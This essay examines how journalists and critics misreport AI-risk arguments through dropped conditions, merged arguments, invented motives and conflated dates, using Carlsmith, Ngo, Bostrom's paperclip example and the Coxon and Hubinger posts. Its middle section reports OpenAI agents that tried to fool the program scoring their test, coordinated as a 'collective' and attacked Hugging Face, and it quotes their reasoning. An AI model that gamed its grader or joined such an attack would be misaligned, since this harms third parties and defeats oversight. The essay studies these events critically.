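No writer can list everything a forecast depends on. Carlsmith writes that people will probably be able to create AI agents that rival or exceed human abilities, "absent catastrophe, deliberate choice, or other disruption of scientific progress". An explainer could safely cut "catastrophe", since readers already assume that a nuclear war would upset most predictions about technology. Cutting "deliberate choice" would do more harm, because the public debate is partly about whether people can choose not to build such systems.

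A condition can also go unstated if the audience can see it. In an online companion to their book, which *The title is reasonable* quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares compare their title to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend who is lifting a vial of poison. The friend is holding the vial, and so understands the warning without an "if". Someone in the next room who heard only "You'll die!" would misunderstand. People who see a headline about AI are usually in a similar position. Many don't know what "it" is, how developers build it, or that Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity can still stop.

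A more serious argument for leaving conditions out is that a condition almost certain to hold adds nothing, so dropping it only saves space. The formula for P(B) implies that P(B) and P(B | A) can never differ by more than the chance that A is false. If there is a 98% chance that somebody will build superintelligence with current methods, then "everyone will die if they do" and "everyone will die" differ in probability by at most two percentage points.

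But if the 98% is the reporter's own estimate, the reporter has added a forecast to the book and attributed it to its authors. A second reporter, who thinks governments will probably agree on a ban, would have to call the same headline a distortion, even if both reporters agreed on everything the book says. Whether AI companies will go on as they are is one of the main disputes about AI risk, and nobody should have to settle it before they can check a summary.

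It is better for a summary to treat a condition the way its source does. Carlsmith gave his first premise a 65% probability, so a summary can't drop it on the grounds that he took it for granted. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their book to persuade people to make its condition false, which would be pointless if they thought it was bound to come true. If an author says a condition is nearly certain to hold, a summary can report that as a second claim.

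Even then, a high probability is a poor reason to cut a condition that depends on the audience. A doctor may be almost sure that a patient won't give up smoking, but should still say "if you keep smoking" before "you will get lung disease", because only the patient can decide to quit. Keeping the condition need not make a headline longer. "Superintelligence Built With Today's Methods Would Kill Everyone, Authors Warn" is one word shorter than BroBible's version and leaves open whether anyone will build it.

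## Separate arguments merged into one

People who call AI dangerous may have different dangers in mind. One expects AI systems to escape human control, another expects terrorists to use them, and both may sign the same open letter. A writer who summarizes "the argument" for AI risk can easily combine the two into an argument that neither person made.

Four arguments come up most often.

| Argument | What happens | What it depends on | What would weaken it |
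|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have, and people can't take it back | AI with unintended goals | Reliable ways to give AI the goals its developers intend |
| Deliberate misuse | People use AI to do great harm, for instance by making a biological weapon | People who want to do this, and AI that helps them | Limits on who can get dangerous tools and materials |
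| Competitive pressure | Rival companies or states take risks that none of them wants, because whoever holds back loses | Rivals who can't trust each other to hold back | An agreement they can enforce |
| Gradual erosion | People lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces them | AI that does most work better or more cheaply than people | Institutions that serve people even when they don't need people's work |

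Evidence about one of these dangers is usually weak evidence about the others. Proof that an AI system always obeys its user would greatly ease concerns about loss of control, but it wouldn't make the system any safer in the hands of a terrorist. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that reducing one danger can even increase another, because some influential alignment techniques plausibly make AI easier to misuse.

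The risks these arguments describe can also contribute to each other. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that somebody could corrupt a system's training and so make it misaligned, and that outside pressures could lead companies to release systems too early. Competitive pressure is particularly easy to misclassify, since authors often use it as a premise in another argument. For example, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies that keep close human oversight will lose ground to companies that hand decisions to AI. Competition here helps explain why people would lose influence, rather than being a separate disaster.

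### Works that pull the arguments apart

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, described being struck at a conference by how much people's reasons for concern varied. He listed six arguments, which he called distinct because a person could believe any one of them without believing the rest:

1. A superintelligent AI will pursue some goal as hard as it can. Nobody can write down human values precisely, so it will seize control in pursuit of the wrong goal.
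2. Even if people knew exactly what goal to give an AI, they don't know how to make it adopt that goal.
3. AI systems will come to dominate the economy, and anyone who slows down to align theirs will lose to competitors who don't.
4. No human can safely hold the absolute power that an obedient AI could provide.
5. People may use AI to invent weapons, entrench a dictatorship or attack infrastructure, or may cause a catastrophe with it by mistake.
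6. AI will have an enormous impact, so it is worth trying to steer. In a stronger version, AI will replace humans as the most intelligent species and end up controlling the future.

Ngo later added a note saying he now considers the first three arguments, along with the stronger version of the sixth, to be aspects of a single "second species" argument, and no longer really sees the fourth as an AI safety problem. A summary that combines the first three is therefore faithful to his later view but not to his original list.

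Tom Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) describes how the case for concern had changed. Early versions, especially Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, combined misaligned AI with a sudden jump in its abilities. They needed the jump because it would let one system overpower everyone else, including other AI systems, before people could learn from their mistakes. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace later argued that misaligned AI could push human values aside without any jump, as it spread through the economy. Other writers worried about misuse, wars between great powers, or competition that erodes human values, none of which requires misalignment.

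Evidence that AI improves gradually would weaken Bostrom's argument but do little damage to the later ones. Adamczewski also observed that the later arguments tended to be less detailed, and that the dangers unrelated to alignment were rarely existential in scale. An explainer that merges the later arguments with Bostrom's can make them seem more thorough, and the dangers they describe more deadly, than their proponents claimed.

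*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates "decisive" risks, in which superintelligent AI causes a sudden catastrophe, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms weaken society until some event makes it collapse for good. Her example of an accumulative risk is set in 2040, after years of manipulation, hacking, surveillance and unemployment caused by AI. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents, and the blackouts lead to market crashes, riots and wars. This scenario doesn't require superintelligence. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks call for central control, much like nuclear non-proliferation rules, while accumulative risks call for many regulators who watch different sectors and share what they find.

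Kulveit and colleagues also describe a gradual process, but one that needs no sudden catastrophe at the end. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work, and that dependence will disappear if AI does the work instead. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for instance, has little incentive to represent its citizens. People could lose their influence even while the economy booms and without AI systems coordinating to seize power. They argue that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this loss.

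Even specialists can merge these two gradual arguments. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control almost the same way Kasirzadeh defines accumulative risk, with a critical event that triggers the catastrophe. But it illustrates the definition with a gradual disempowerment scenario that could happen without a critical event, in which AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford basic necessities.

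### Showing people one argument at a time

The longest of these lists is AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which Katja Grace and Nathan Young published in 2024. It gives each argument a few numbered lines, followed by objections. Grace and Young also polled Americans to see whether the arguments they found weak would fail to convince others.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a study in which participants first estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. Each then read one of eleven texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a second estimate. Ten of the texts were the arguments, and the eleventh was a control. The control was also described to participants as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might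 contribute a lot to music production.

In the main poll of 500 people, 65% gave the same estimate both times, 20% raised theirs and 15% lowered it. The average estimate began at 24% and rose by about 1.3% (presumably percentage points) among those who read a real argument. This small effect could be due to chance. If everyone who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap at least this large between the number who raised it and the number who lowered it would appear about 7% of the time.

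Some arguments did better than others.

| Effect on estimates | Arguments |
|---|---|
| Raised them most | People given much more power may choose outcomes that others find catastrophic; AI may spread dangerous technologies; events may move too fast for people to steer |
| In between | AI may dominate humans as a superior species; capable AI may pursue goals that conflict with ours; people may hand over most decisions to AI |
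| Raised them least | Nobody understands how AI systems work inside; AI will have large impacts; AI will intensify competition; experts think there is a risk |

The ranking is shaky because only about 45 people read each text, and perhaps 16 of them changed their estimates. The ratings are also doubtful. The text about music was rated third most compelling of the eleven, but some participants may simply have agreed that AI will matter to music.

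The appeal to experts came last, possibly because deferring to the experts it mentioned meant lowering one's estimate of the risk. A commenter on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* pointed out that the appeal mentioned experts who put the risk at around 5%. The median participant started at 11%.

In an earlier, smaller poll that listed objections under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 did not change them. When Grace and Young removed the objections, estimates rose overall. With so few people this is only suggestive, but whether an explainer includes objections may affect readers more than which argument it presents.

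If the ranking is roughly right, the most persuasive arguments focus more on what people might do with AI, or how they might fail to keep up with it, than on AI turning against them. A campaigner who merges all ten arguments could win support by talking about dangerous weapons and then count those supporters as believers in an AI takeover.

### A premise from the wrong argument

Two arguments may have been merged if a premise from one is used to support the conclusion of the other. Swoboda and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which scientists took an AI system built to design medicines and had it generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. This is good evidence that people could misuse AI, but it doesn't support an explainer's claim that we may lose control of AI, because the system did exactly what the scientists asked.

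Sometimes two arguments get merged because they use the same word in different senses. A chatbot that flatters its users against its developers' wishes is misaligned in the ordinary sense, but nobody would expect it to overthrow a government. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which examines the case from a sceptic's point of view, argues that the step from misaligned AI to human disempowerment requires a much stronger kind of misalignment. One candidate is giving far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. Examples of misbehaving chatbots don't show that future systems will be misaligned in that stronger sense.

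Before concluding that a summary has merged two arguments, a checker should see whether the source connects them itself. For example, an author might argue that terrorists will deliberately train an AI system to seek power. Misuse would then be a premise in an argument about loss of control, and a summary that separated the two would be wrong.

### Answering one argument and dismissing them all

Another sign is that someone rebuts one argument and claims to have rebutted them all. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks this is common. He writes that people who find it implausible that a superintelligence would go rogue "may then dismiss" existential risk altogether. He sees this especially in reactions to Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that wipes out humanity to make more paperclips, and cites the psychologist Steven Pinker's irritation with it.

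Nielsen's own main example is a doomsday cult that asks a superintelligent AI to design a virus. Aum Shinrikyo, a real doomsday cult, attacked people in Japan with sarin gas in the 1990s. A historian he quotes says it had enough sarin to kill over four million people. An off switch for disobedient AI would not help against a cult whose AI obeys it.

Splitting an argument that its author regards as one can distort it as much as merging two separate arguments. For example, classifying Nielsen's argument as one about "misuse" would be a mistake. He complains that people misunderstand him in this way, and says the basic problem is the power AI confers, whether humans or machines wield it.

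Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a popular reply to fears of superintelligence, which they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. According to this argument, humanity would have many chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence, starting with the decision whether to build one. They draw partly on a remark by Eric Schmidt, then a senior Google executive, who asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. They limit the conclusion to threats from superintelligent AI, which is all the argument could establish. A columnist who quoted Schmidt to show that AI poses no existential risk would be stretching the argument to cover misuse of AI as well.

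By 2023, Schmidt was warning that AI does pose an existential risk, mainly because of malicious use. Swoboda and colleagues say he seems to have changed his mind, but he could consistently believe that people would switch off a rogue AI and that criminals might do terrible things with an obedient one.

The Argument from Human Frailty, which Swoboda and colleagues examine, makes the mistake more directly. Its premises are that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as recklessness and malice, and that there are other good reasons to guard against those failings. Its conclusion is that takeover scenarios deserve few resources. It relies partly on the claim that misuse is a more pressing danger than a power-hungry superintelligence. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that AI systems will stay under control. Swoboda and colleagues also reject the conclusion, partly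 because society can work on both problems.

It is harder to say which critics make this argument. Swoboda and colleagues assembled it from many people's remarks. They say they are "less concerned with exegetic accuracy" and do not attribute the premises to anyone in particular. That is a reasonable way to evaluate a line of thought, but a poor guide to what any one critic believes. For example, they cite Geoffrey Hinton on the danger of a rogue political actor. Hinton is also among the best-known people warning that AI could escape control, so a journalist who attributed the whole argument to everyone cited would wrongly report that he dismisses that risk.

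Software can also merge separate arguments. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used AI models to extract people's reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They list a single conclusion for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that the dangers of rogue superintelligence, biological weapons and manipulative AI are exaggerated and that gradual development and countermeasures can keep them in check. One of the reasons listed is that people's AI assistants will block manipulative messages as a spam filter blocks junk mail. This answers the worry about manipulation but not the one about biological weapons. LeCun gave other reasons too, and the software worded the combined conclusion, so one would need to listen to the interview to tell whether he merged the three risks himself.

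Other critics address only one kind of argument. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises only gradual scenarios, chiefly those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that society would slide towards disaster without serious resistance. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence governments and public opinion, making resistance harder. This dispute has no bearing on a sudden takeover or a terrorist attack, so a headline such as "Philosopher Casts Doubt on AI Doom" would mislead readers about the scope of Jedlička's criticism.

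### When several arguments support one concern

Advocates can reply that merging the arguments does little harm, since all of them are reasons to worry. Ngo, crediting Beth Barnes, draws a comparison with nuclear weapons before any had been built. People could have feared that a government would use one deliberately, that one would go off by accident, that the chain reaction would be much larger than expected, or that the weapons would destabilise politics. Ruling out a runaway chain reaction would not have prevented a deliberate attack, and people were right to worry even though their reasons differed.

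This is a good defence of making several arguments, but not of blending them, because their combined weight depends on how they are related. Suppose four arguments each give a 5% chance of catastrophe. If they describe independent routes to catastrophe, the overall chance is about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). If they all describe the same route, it is still 5%.

Many AI risk arguments overlap. Grace and Young warn in a footnote to their list that the ten arguments often don't point to independent scenarios or use independent evidence. Ngo came to see several of his own arguments as one. He thought the growing number of arguments was weak evidence against their quality, since people who keep a conclusion while changing their reasons may be rationalising. An early contributor to the field objected that many of the supposedly new arguments had been made from the start, but with less emphasis.

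A reteller also shouldn't assume that a speaker is combining several arguments for one conclusion. Of the 1,943 conclusions that Koçak and colleagues extracted from podcasts, only 118 (6.1%) rested on more than one chain of reasoning, though podcast guests may be less thorough than authors.

When an author combines several arguments, a faithful summary identifies each one, keeps its premises with its own conclusion, and makes clear whether the author considers the arguments independent. If different people made the arguments, it also attributes each one, so that readers don't confuse one person's dates with another's. For example: "She gives three separate reasons for concern. Terrorists could use AI to make weapons, AI systems could escape human control, or people could lose their influence as AI replaces them at work. She thinks any one of these could be disastrous."

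A merged version might read, "She warns that AI will fall into the wrong hands, escape our control and take over." This turns three alternatives into three steps in a sequence, so readers would think that keeping AI out of the wrong hands would prevent the other two.

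## Added motives and added dates

A reporter who writes "She thinks AI systems could escape human control" may have left out a great deal for lack of space. That excuse doesn't work for "She thinks AI systems could come to resent us and escape our control by 2030", which is almost twice as long because it adds a motive and a date she never gave.

Writers add motives and dates because readers want to know why anyone would cause a harm and how long they have before it happens. On September 8, 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a warning about AI that drew more than 150 million views. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) recalls a friend then asking for thoughts on "the impending AI apocalypse". Three days after the post, Coxon was a guest on TMZ Live. According to the opening line of TMZ's *A.I. Researcher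 Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026), he was revealing "just how much time we have left". Coxon instead gave a probability, a 10% chance of human extinction in the next ten years if AI companies don't get things in check.

### Power without malice

Carlsmith's argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so an AI system does not need to feel anything to seek power. A system trying to cure a disease will do better with more money and computers, and worse if an engineer switches it off, regardless of what it thinks of the engineer.

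Yudkowsky made the point in a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you". He adds that people are made of atoms the AI could use for something else. Similarly, a farmer who ploughs a field may kill the mice that live there without having anything against them.

The motive matters because each one suggests a different remedy.

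| Supposed motive | What the AI system would do | What would seem to make it safe |
|---|---|---|
| Hatred | Harm people even when it gains nothing by it | Treating it kindly, or building it without emotions |
| Rebellion | Resist people because they give it orders | Giving it more freedom |
| A will to live | Avoid shutdown even when shutdown would serve its goal | Building it without a survival instinct |
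| Power as a means | Seek power whenever power helps with its goal | Giving it goals that don't reward taking power, or getting it to accept correction |

Of these motives, the will to live is the easiest to confuse with seeking power as a means to a goal, because a system that resists being switched off looks as though it fears death. But if staying on no longer helped it reach its goal, a system that valued running only as a means would let the engineer switch it off, while one that wanted to live would still resist.

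Adding malice also makes the argument easier to dismiss, since "computers don't have feelings" is a decent answer to a story about hatred. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) expects any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity to be intelligent enough to value it, and so not to "seek to exterminate us deliberately". That leaves out a system that takes what people need without wishing to exterminate anyone. Franzen does mention accidental destruction, and also argues that people could fight back with the help of other AI systems, which doesn't depend on the AI's motives. The column's illustration, a robot staring at knives, suggests malice, but the text doesn't claim that anybody else believes in murderous machines, so it is at worst an incomplete rebuttal.

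Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, comes closer to attributing malice to his opponents. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he says that "Doomers" are "implicitly or explicitly imagining" an enormous war between humans and machines. Some of them may be, but Carlsmith allows for AI systems gaining most of their power by selling useful goods and services, which is not much like a war. The word "implicitly" shows that Marcus is partly drawing his own inference. Writing "I think their scenario amounts to a war" would have been clearer, because readers could then judge the inference.

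Sympathetic coverage has the same problem. According to i24NEWS's *A senior AI researcher who resigned warns*, Coxon described attacks by "autonomous agents with free will". None of the remarks quoted in the article mentions free will, and the danger doesn't depend on it.

Coxon told CBS News, in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill"* (2026), that the development of AI "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator'". A journalist who connects him with that film about killer robots isn't inventing the connection. But he was comparing the way AI is developing with science fiction, which doesn't imply that he expects machines to hate us.

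Writers also add motives to people and companies. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes posts in which Anthropic employees say that AI could cause human extinction. Newport calls these statements a threat in his title, but to threaten is to say that one intends to do harm, or will do it unless one gets something. The employees were describing an outcome they feared, and one of them, Hubinger, wrote in the same post that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". Newport finds it outrageous to build something while believing it might kill everyone, and a writer can make that criticism without calling the admission a threat.

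Newport is more careful later, when he asks why AI companies put so much effort into agents that run for days without supervision. He suspects a quasi-religious belief in technological salvation, but introduces this with "I'm not certain of the answer, but if I were to guess". Readers can reject that guess without being misled about what the companies have said.

### A "fanatically devoted collective"

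Added motives are harder to identify when an AI system behaves as if it had one. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had been taking a cybersecurity test, and many were trying to fool the program they thought would score it. Two staff members of METR, an independent AI evaluator, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' written reasoning. They found that some agents were willing "to risk failing their own task for the good of the 'collective'" (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

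In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the agents "essentially acted as a fanatically devoted collective", "sacrificing themselves for the success of the group". He linked the phrase to the investigators' report, so a hurried reader could take it for their conclusion.

Good evidence supports the word "devoted". Wijk and colleagues found that agents usually shared what they learned even when doing so didn't clearly help with their own task, and didn't seem to leave the work to others. One agent promised to run a risky experiment, reasoning, "We should obey collective." It later hesitated to give up the rest of its run, but decided that "fairness says go". Franzen reports that OpenAI's own investigation found agents calling themselves a "swarm" or "collective", so Amodei didn't make up that part.

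"Fanatically" is harder to defend. We call people fanatics when no loss or argument will deter them, but several of these agents weighed what they stood to lose. One decided to give up its run after reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It thought it was giving up little because its score was probably lost anyway. Another abandoned a risky experiment because the likely benefit to the others was too small to justify the danger to its own result. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and refused to join it.

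The investigators also had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents or strengthening the group | 21 |

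The agents seem to have joined the attack more out of shared interest than devotion. But the table covers only their reasons for joining, not why some risked their own scores, and the investigators didn't have time to check the labels in detail.

Some people would avoid motive words for AI altogether. A commenter on Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) wondered whether "rogue agency" was the best description, since the system might just be trying very hard to complete its task, with communication and concealment as useful steps. Another reason for caution is that AI models learn to write from human text, so "sacrifice" may be the usual word for such a plan, whatever produces the behaviour. One researcher also told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain much of what looks like loyalty. And the model that helped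 analyse the transcripts often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make the agents' reasons sound nobler than they were.

Cotra, one of the three investigators, uses motive words freely. Her post has sections on "the agents' actual goals" and "the peer altruism", and she considers the agents' motives part of what made the incident so concerning. The strongest argument for using such words is that they help people predict behaviour. Someone told only that each agent was trying to pass its own test would not have expected agents to run experiments that could help only others. The commenter's explanation can account for some of these cases, because many agents believed they had already failed, but it does not explain well the behaviour of those that still had something to lose.

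A motive word seems fair if it describes behaviour the source reports and doesn't lead readers to expect behaviour the source gives no reason to expect. "Cooperative" easily passes. "Altruistic" passes if readers understand that it describes what the agents did and wrote, and leaves open whether they felt anything. "Fanatical" fails because readers would expect agents that never hesitate. "Vengeful" or "afraid to die" would be worse, and the second conflicts with the evidence, since several agents ended their own runs early to get information for the rest.

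Amodei's "essentially acted as" partly meets this standard, because it compares the agents' conduct to a devoted group's without claiming that they were one. Franzen leaves those words out of his article and writes that Amodei "describes them as" a fanatically devoted collective. Anyone who repeats the phrase should keep the qualification and attribute the phrase to Amodei. Someone who only wants to report the finding could write, without mentioning fanaticism or devotion, that some agents took risks with their own scores to help the others.

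### Two decades merged into one date

Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". About an hour and a half later, Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." VandeHei and Allen quoted both posts in full.

The two statements are easy to conflate because both use the word "decade". Coxon meant the 2020s, which had about four years left at most, while Hubinger meant the ten years to September 2036. Only Hubinger gave a probability, and it covers a period more than twice as long as Coxon's.

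Two days later, the headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date and attributed the result to Coxon, though neither man had said this. If Hubinger had meant exactly 10% over ten years, the chance by the end of 2030 could be anything from zero to 10%. It would be about 4% if the risk were the same every month, though he might well think it varies from year to year. Chen's article reports the two statements separately and correctly, so only someone who read just the headline would get the wrong figure.

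The mistake can also make the date later. The headline of Williamson (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, combines Coxon's "could kill us all" with a period close to Hubinger's in a single quotation. The article itself quotes Coxon correctly.

Neither error saved much space. The Fox Business story *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) fitted both Hubinger's probability and his time period into a 15-word headline. Changing "by the end of the decade" to "by 2030" saves four words and is reasonable rounding for most purposes. Forlini's headline makes that change and keeps "could", so its date is close enough. Later in the article, though, Forlini complains that Coxon "claims the AI could kill us someday", which drops the date given in the headline.

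Coxon's sentence was also about what other people believe. A news report in Fortune (2026) attributes the belief to "some working on AI development", who think the technology could "threaten human life" before the decade is out. This keeps the date and whose belief it is, but "threaten human life" is much weaker than "kill us all" because it also covers dangers that wouldn't kill everyone, such as a flood. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) reports that Coxon posted that "without regulation, he believes" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That turns the builders' belief into his own and adds a condition that his sentence didn't have.

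### How soon is "very soon"?

The news site Zeteo collected posts from people in the industry who agreed with Coxon. The full headline of Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) refers to nine experts "Warning It Could Kill Us All Very Soon". It keeps the "could" but replaces several different statements about time with the vague "Very Soon".

When the subject is the end of humanity, "very soon" may mean four years or even ten. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing advanced AI, gave the phrase some support by writing that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years". But Anna Wang and Drake Thomas of Anthropic and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, gave no date in the posts that Zeteo reproduced. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote, "I don't know what my probabilities are on literal extinction". A reader would conclude that all nine had warned of imminent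 extinction, when several had warned only that it was possible.

"Very soon" may also make people afraid of the chatbots they already use. Coxon told CNN's Anderson Cooper that current models weren't intelligent enough to cause extinction, but that he was alarmed by how fast they were improving. According to Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'*, Hubinger also considers the risk from current models low and worries about a future superintelligence.

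Marcus's reply to the CNN interview has the headline "No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030". The headline keeps Coxon's date but attaches it to a different claim.

| Statement | How likely | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon's post | "Could" | End of the decade |
| Hubinger's post | More than 10% | Within ten years |
| Chen's headline | 10% | 2030 |
| Zeteo's headline | "Could" | "Very soon" |
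| Marcus's headline | "Is not going to" | 2030 |

If Marcus's headline is his own forecast, it is a fair reply, just as "It's not going to rain" is a fair reply to "It could rain". But people usually write "No, X is not going to happen" to someone who has said that it will, so many readers will assume that Coxon had predicted the end of humanity by 2030. Marcus doesn't claim this in the article, where he quotes the posts and writes that Coxon told viewers the human species "might not be here in five years". He also objects that nobody has explained in enough detail how AI would kill everyone.

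If people are still alive in January 2031, Marcus's forecast will have come true. This won't show that Coxon or Hubinger was wrong, and Hubinger's ten-year period will have more than five years left.

Other writers turned the warning into a prediction. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* calls Coxon's statement a "prophecy of doom" before conceding that his message was "a little more subtle": competition between AI companies could lead to AI that nobody can control.

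A critic can attack a claim scathingly without changing it. In Gold (2026), *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, an engineer argues that Hubinger shouldn't have put a number on the risk, because nobody has seen AI cause an extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold still reports the number exactly, as a greater than 10% chance in the next decade. This makes the objection stronger, because Hubinger can't reply that he was misquoted.

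### A date for the wrong event

A source may give a date for one step of an argument, and a reteller may then attach that date to a later step. In the CNN interview, Coxon said there was a "very real possibility" that AI would begin improving itself in the next year or two. That would start a phase in which, as he understood Hubinger, "there is a chance that we could all die". He then added, "That is coming soon."

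"That" refers to the phase, in which people might or might not die. The i24NEWS headline quotes Coxon as warning that "The scenario in which we all die is coming soon", which makes it sound as if he had announced the deaths themselves. Grabien's clip *Fmr. Anthropic Researcher* kept more of the uncertainty. Its headline mentions "a chance we could all die" but puts that chance "in the immediate future", which is when Coxon had said the self-improvement would happen.

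Readers can make this mistake even when they read the original argument. Cotra wrote that the Hugging Face incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She also expected that within six months AI agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. A commenter listed possible ways for AI to take over and objected that most of them wouldn't be available in six months. Another replied that Cotra had apparently meant the hidden operation, which would be only the first step towards a takeover. Cotra had by then expanded the passage in response to questions. When a writer gives a date for one step of a longer argument, it helps to say in the same sentence that the date isn't for the final step.

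### When a writer may supply a date

A reteller can fairly add a date if the source gives it elsewhere and the reteller says where. Coxon's post contained no probability, but an article written after September 11 could add that he had since told TMZ he saw a 10% chance of extinction in the next ten years, unless companies got things under control. That interview wouldn't justify Chen's headline, which appeared earlier and has a different deadline.

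Writers can also add a date of their own if they make clear that it is theirs. An opinion columnist can write, "Hubinger gives no date for superintelligence, but I expect it by 2029." Writing "Hubinger warns of superintelligence by 2029" would wrongly attribute the columnist's guess to Hubinger, even if the guess turns out to be right.

Sometimes a date is worth adding even though the source didn't state it. "Within the next decade" was clear on the day Hubinger wrote it, but someone who hears it in a video in 2030 may count from 2030 and conclude that he meant 2040. Changing it to "by September 2036" prevents that misreading.

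## Vivid examples in place of general claims

A fire officer who wants people to watch their stoves may tell them about a family whose chip pan burst into flames. The story works if listeners learn never to leave hot oil unattended. But the example can replace the general claim in listeners' minds. Those who learn only that chip pans are dangerous may throw theirs away and go on leaving a frying pan on the heat.

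A writer can check whether an example has replaced the general claim by asking whether readers would think the argument had failed if someone proved the example impossible. If an engineer showed that the family's pan could never have caught fire in the way the officer described, people who had understood the warning would still watch the stove, but people who knew only the story might stop.

An impossible example can still be useful. *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), Erik J. Larson's essay on thought experiments, describes how Einstein, at 16, imagined keeping pace with a ray of light. Nobody can do that, but imagining it helped lead him to special relativity.

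ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios that researchers say could put humanity* (2026) describes a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons because of safeguards in the systems that control them. A reader whose only example of AI risk is a nuclear war started by AI might take this as proof that AI can't wipe out humanity. The article avoids this problem by also discussing engineered diseases and misaligned AI.

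### The paperclip maximizer

The best-known example in the debate is an AI system that destroys the world to make paperclips. People have used it to support at least four different claims.

Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) uses the paperclip example twice, first to argue that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence might want only to serve humanity, with no wish to rebel, or its sole goal might be "something completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible". The two examples show that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, whether kind, harmful or pointless. A retelling that keeps only the paperclips leaves out the possibility of a kind goal.

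Later in the paper, Bostrom illustrates why good intentions aren't enough by imagining well-meaning programmers who make a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals. Its goal ends up being to make paperclips, so it turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

Popular versions of the paperclip example often include an order to make paperclips, though neither passage does. In *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, published in the Chicago Sun-Times, Steinberg credits Bostrom with an AI program "tasked with making as many paperclips as possible" that "conspired" to turn everything on Earth into them. Bostrom's paper mentions neither a task nor a conspiracy. Walsh (2026), *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, is a book extract on Live Science. The summary that introduces it doesn't mention paperclips, but it also attributes the disaster to an instruction,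 "a poorly thought out prompt", much as Midas brought ruin on himself by wishing that everything he touched would turn to gold.

Bostrom somewhat encouraged the careless-order version by ending the passage about the programmers with a warning to be careful what we wish for. But he also suggests that a superintelligence could help people work out what they meant by a request, which would make bad wording less dangerous. This works only if the machine already has the goal of helping, so he places more emphasis on its initial goals.

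Yudkowsky later gave the example another meaning. According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, many people thought it was about outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the correct goal. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant inner alignment, the problem of making a system adopt the goal it is given. In his version, people give the AI some other goal, but its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to humans. The renamed entry therefore describes tiny squiggles shaped like paperclips, which nobody would ask an AI to make.

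| Version | Where the goal comes from | Claim it supports | What would seem to prevent the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
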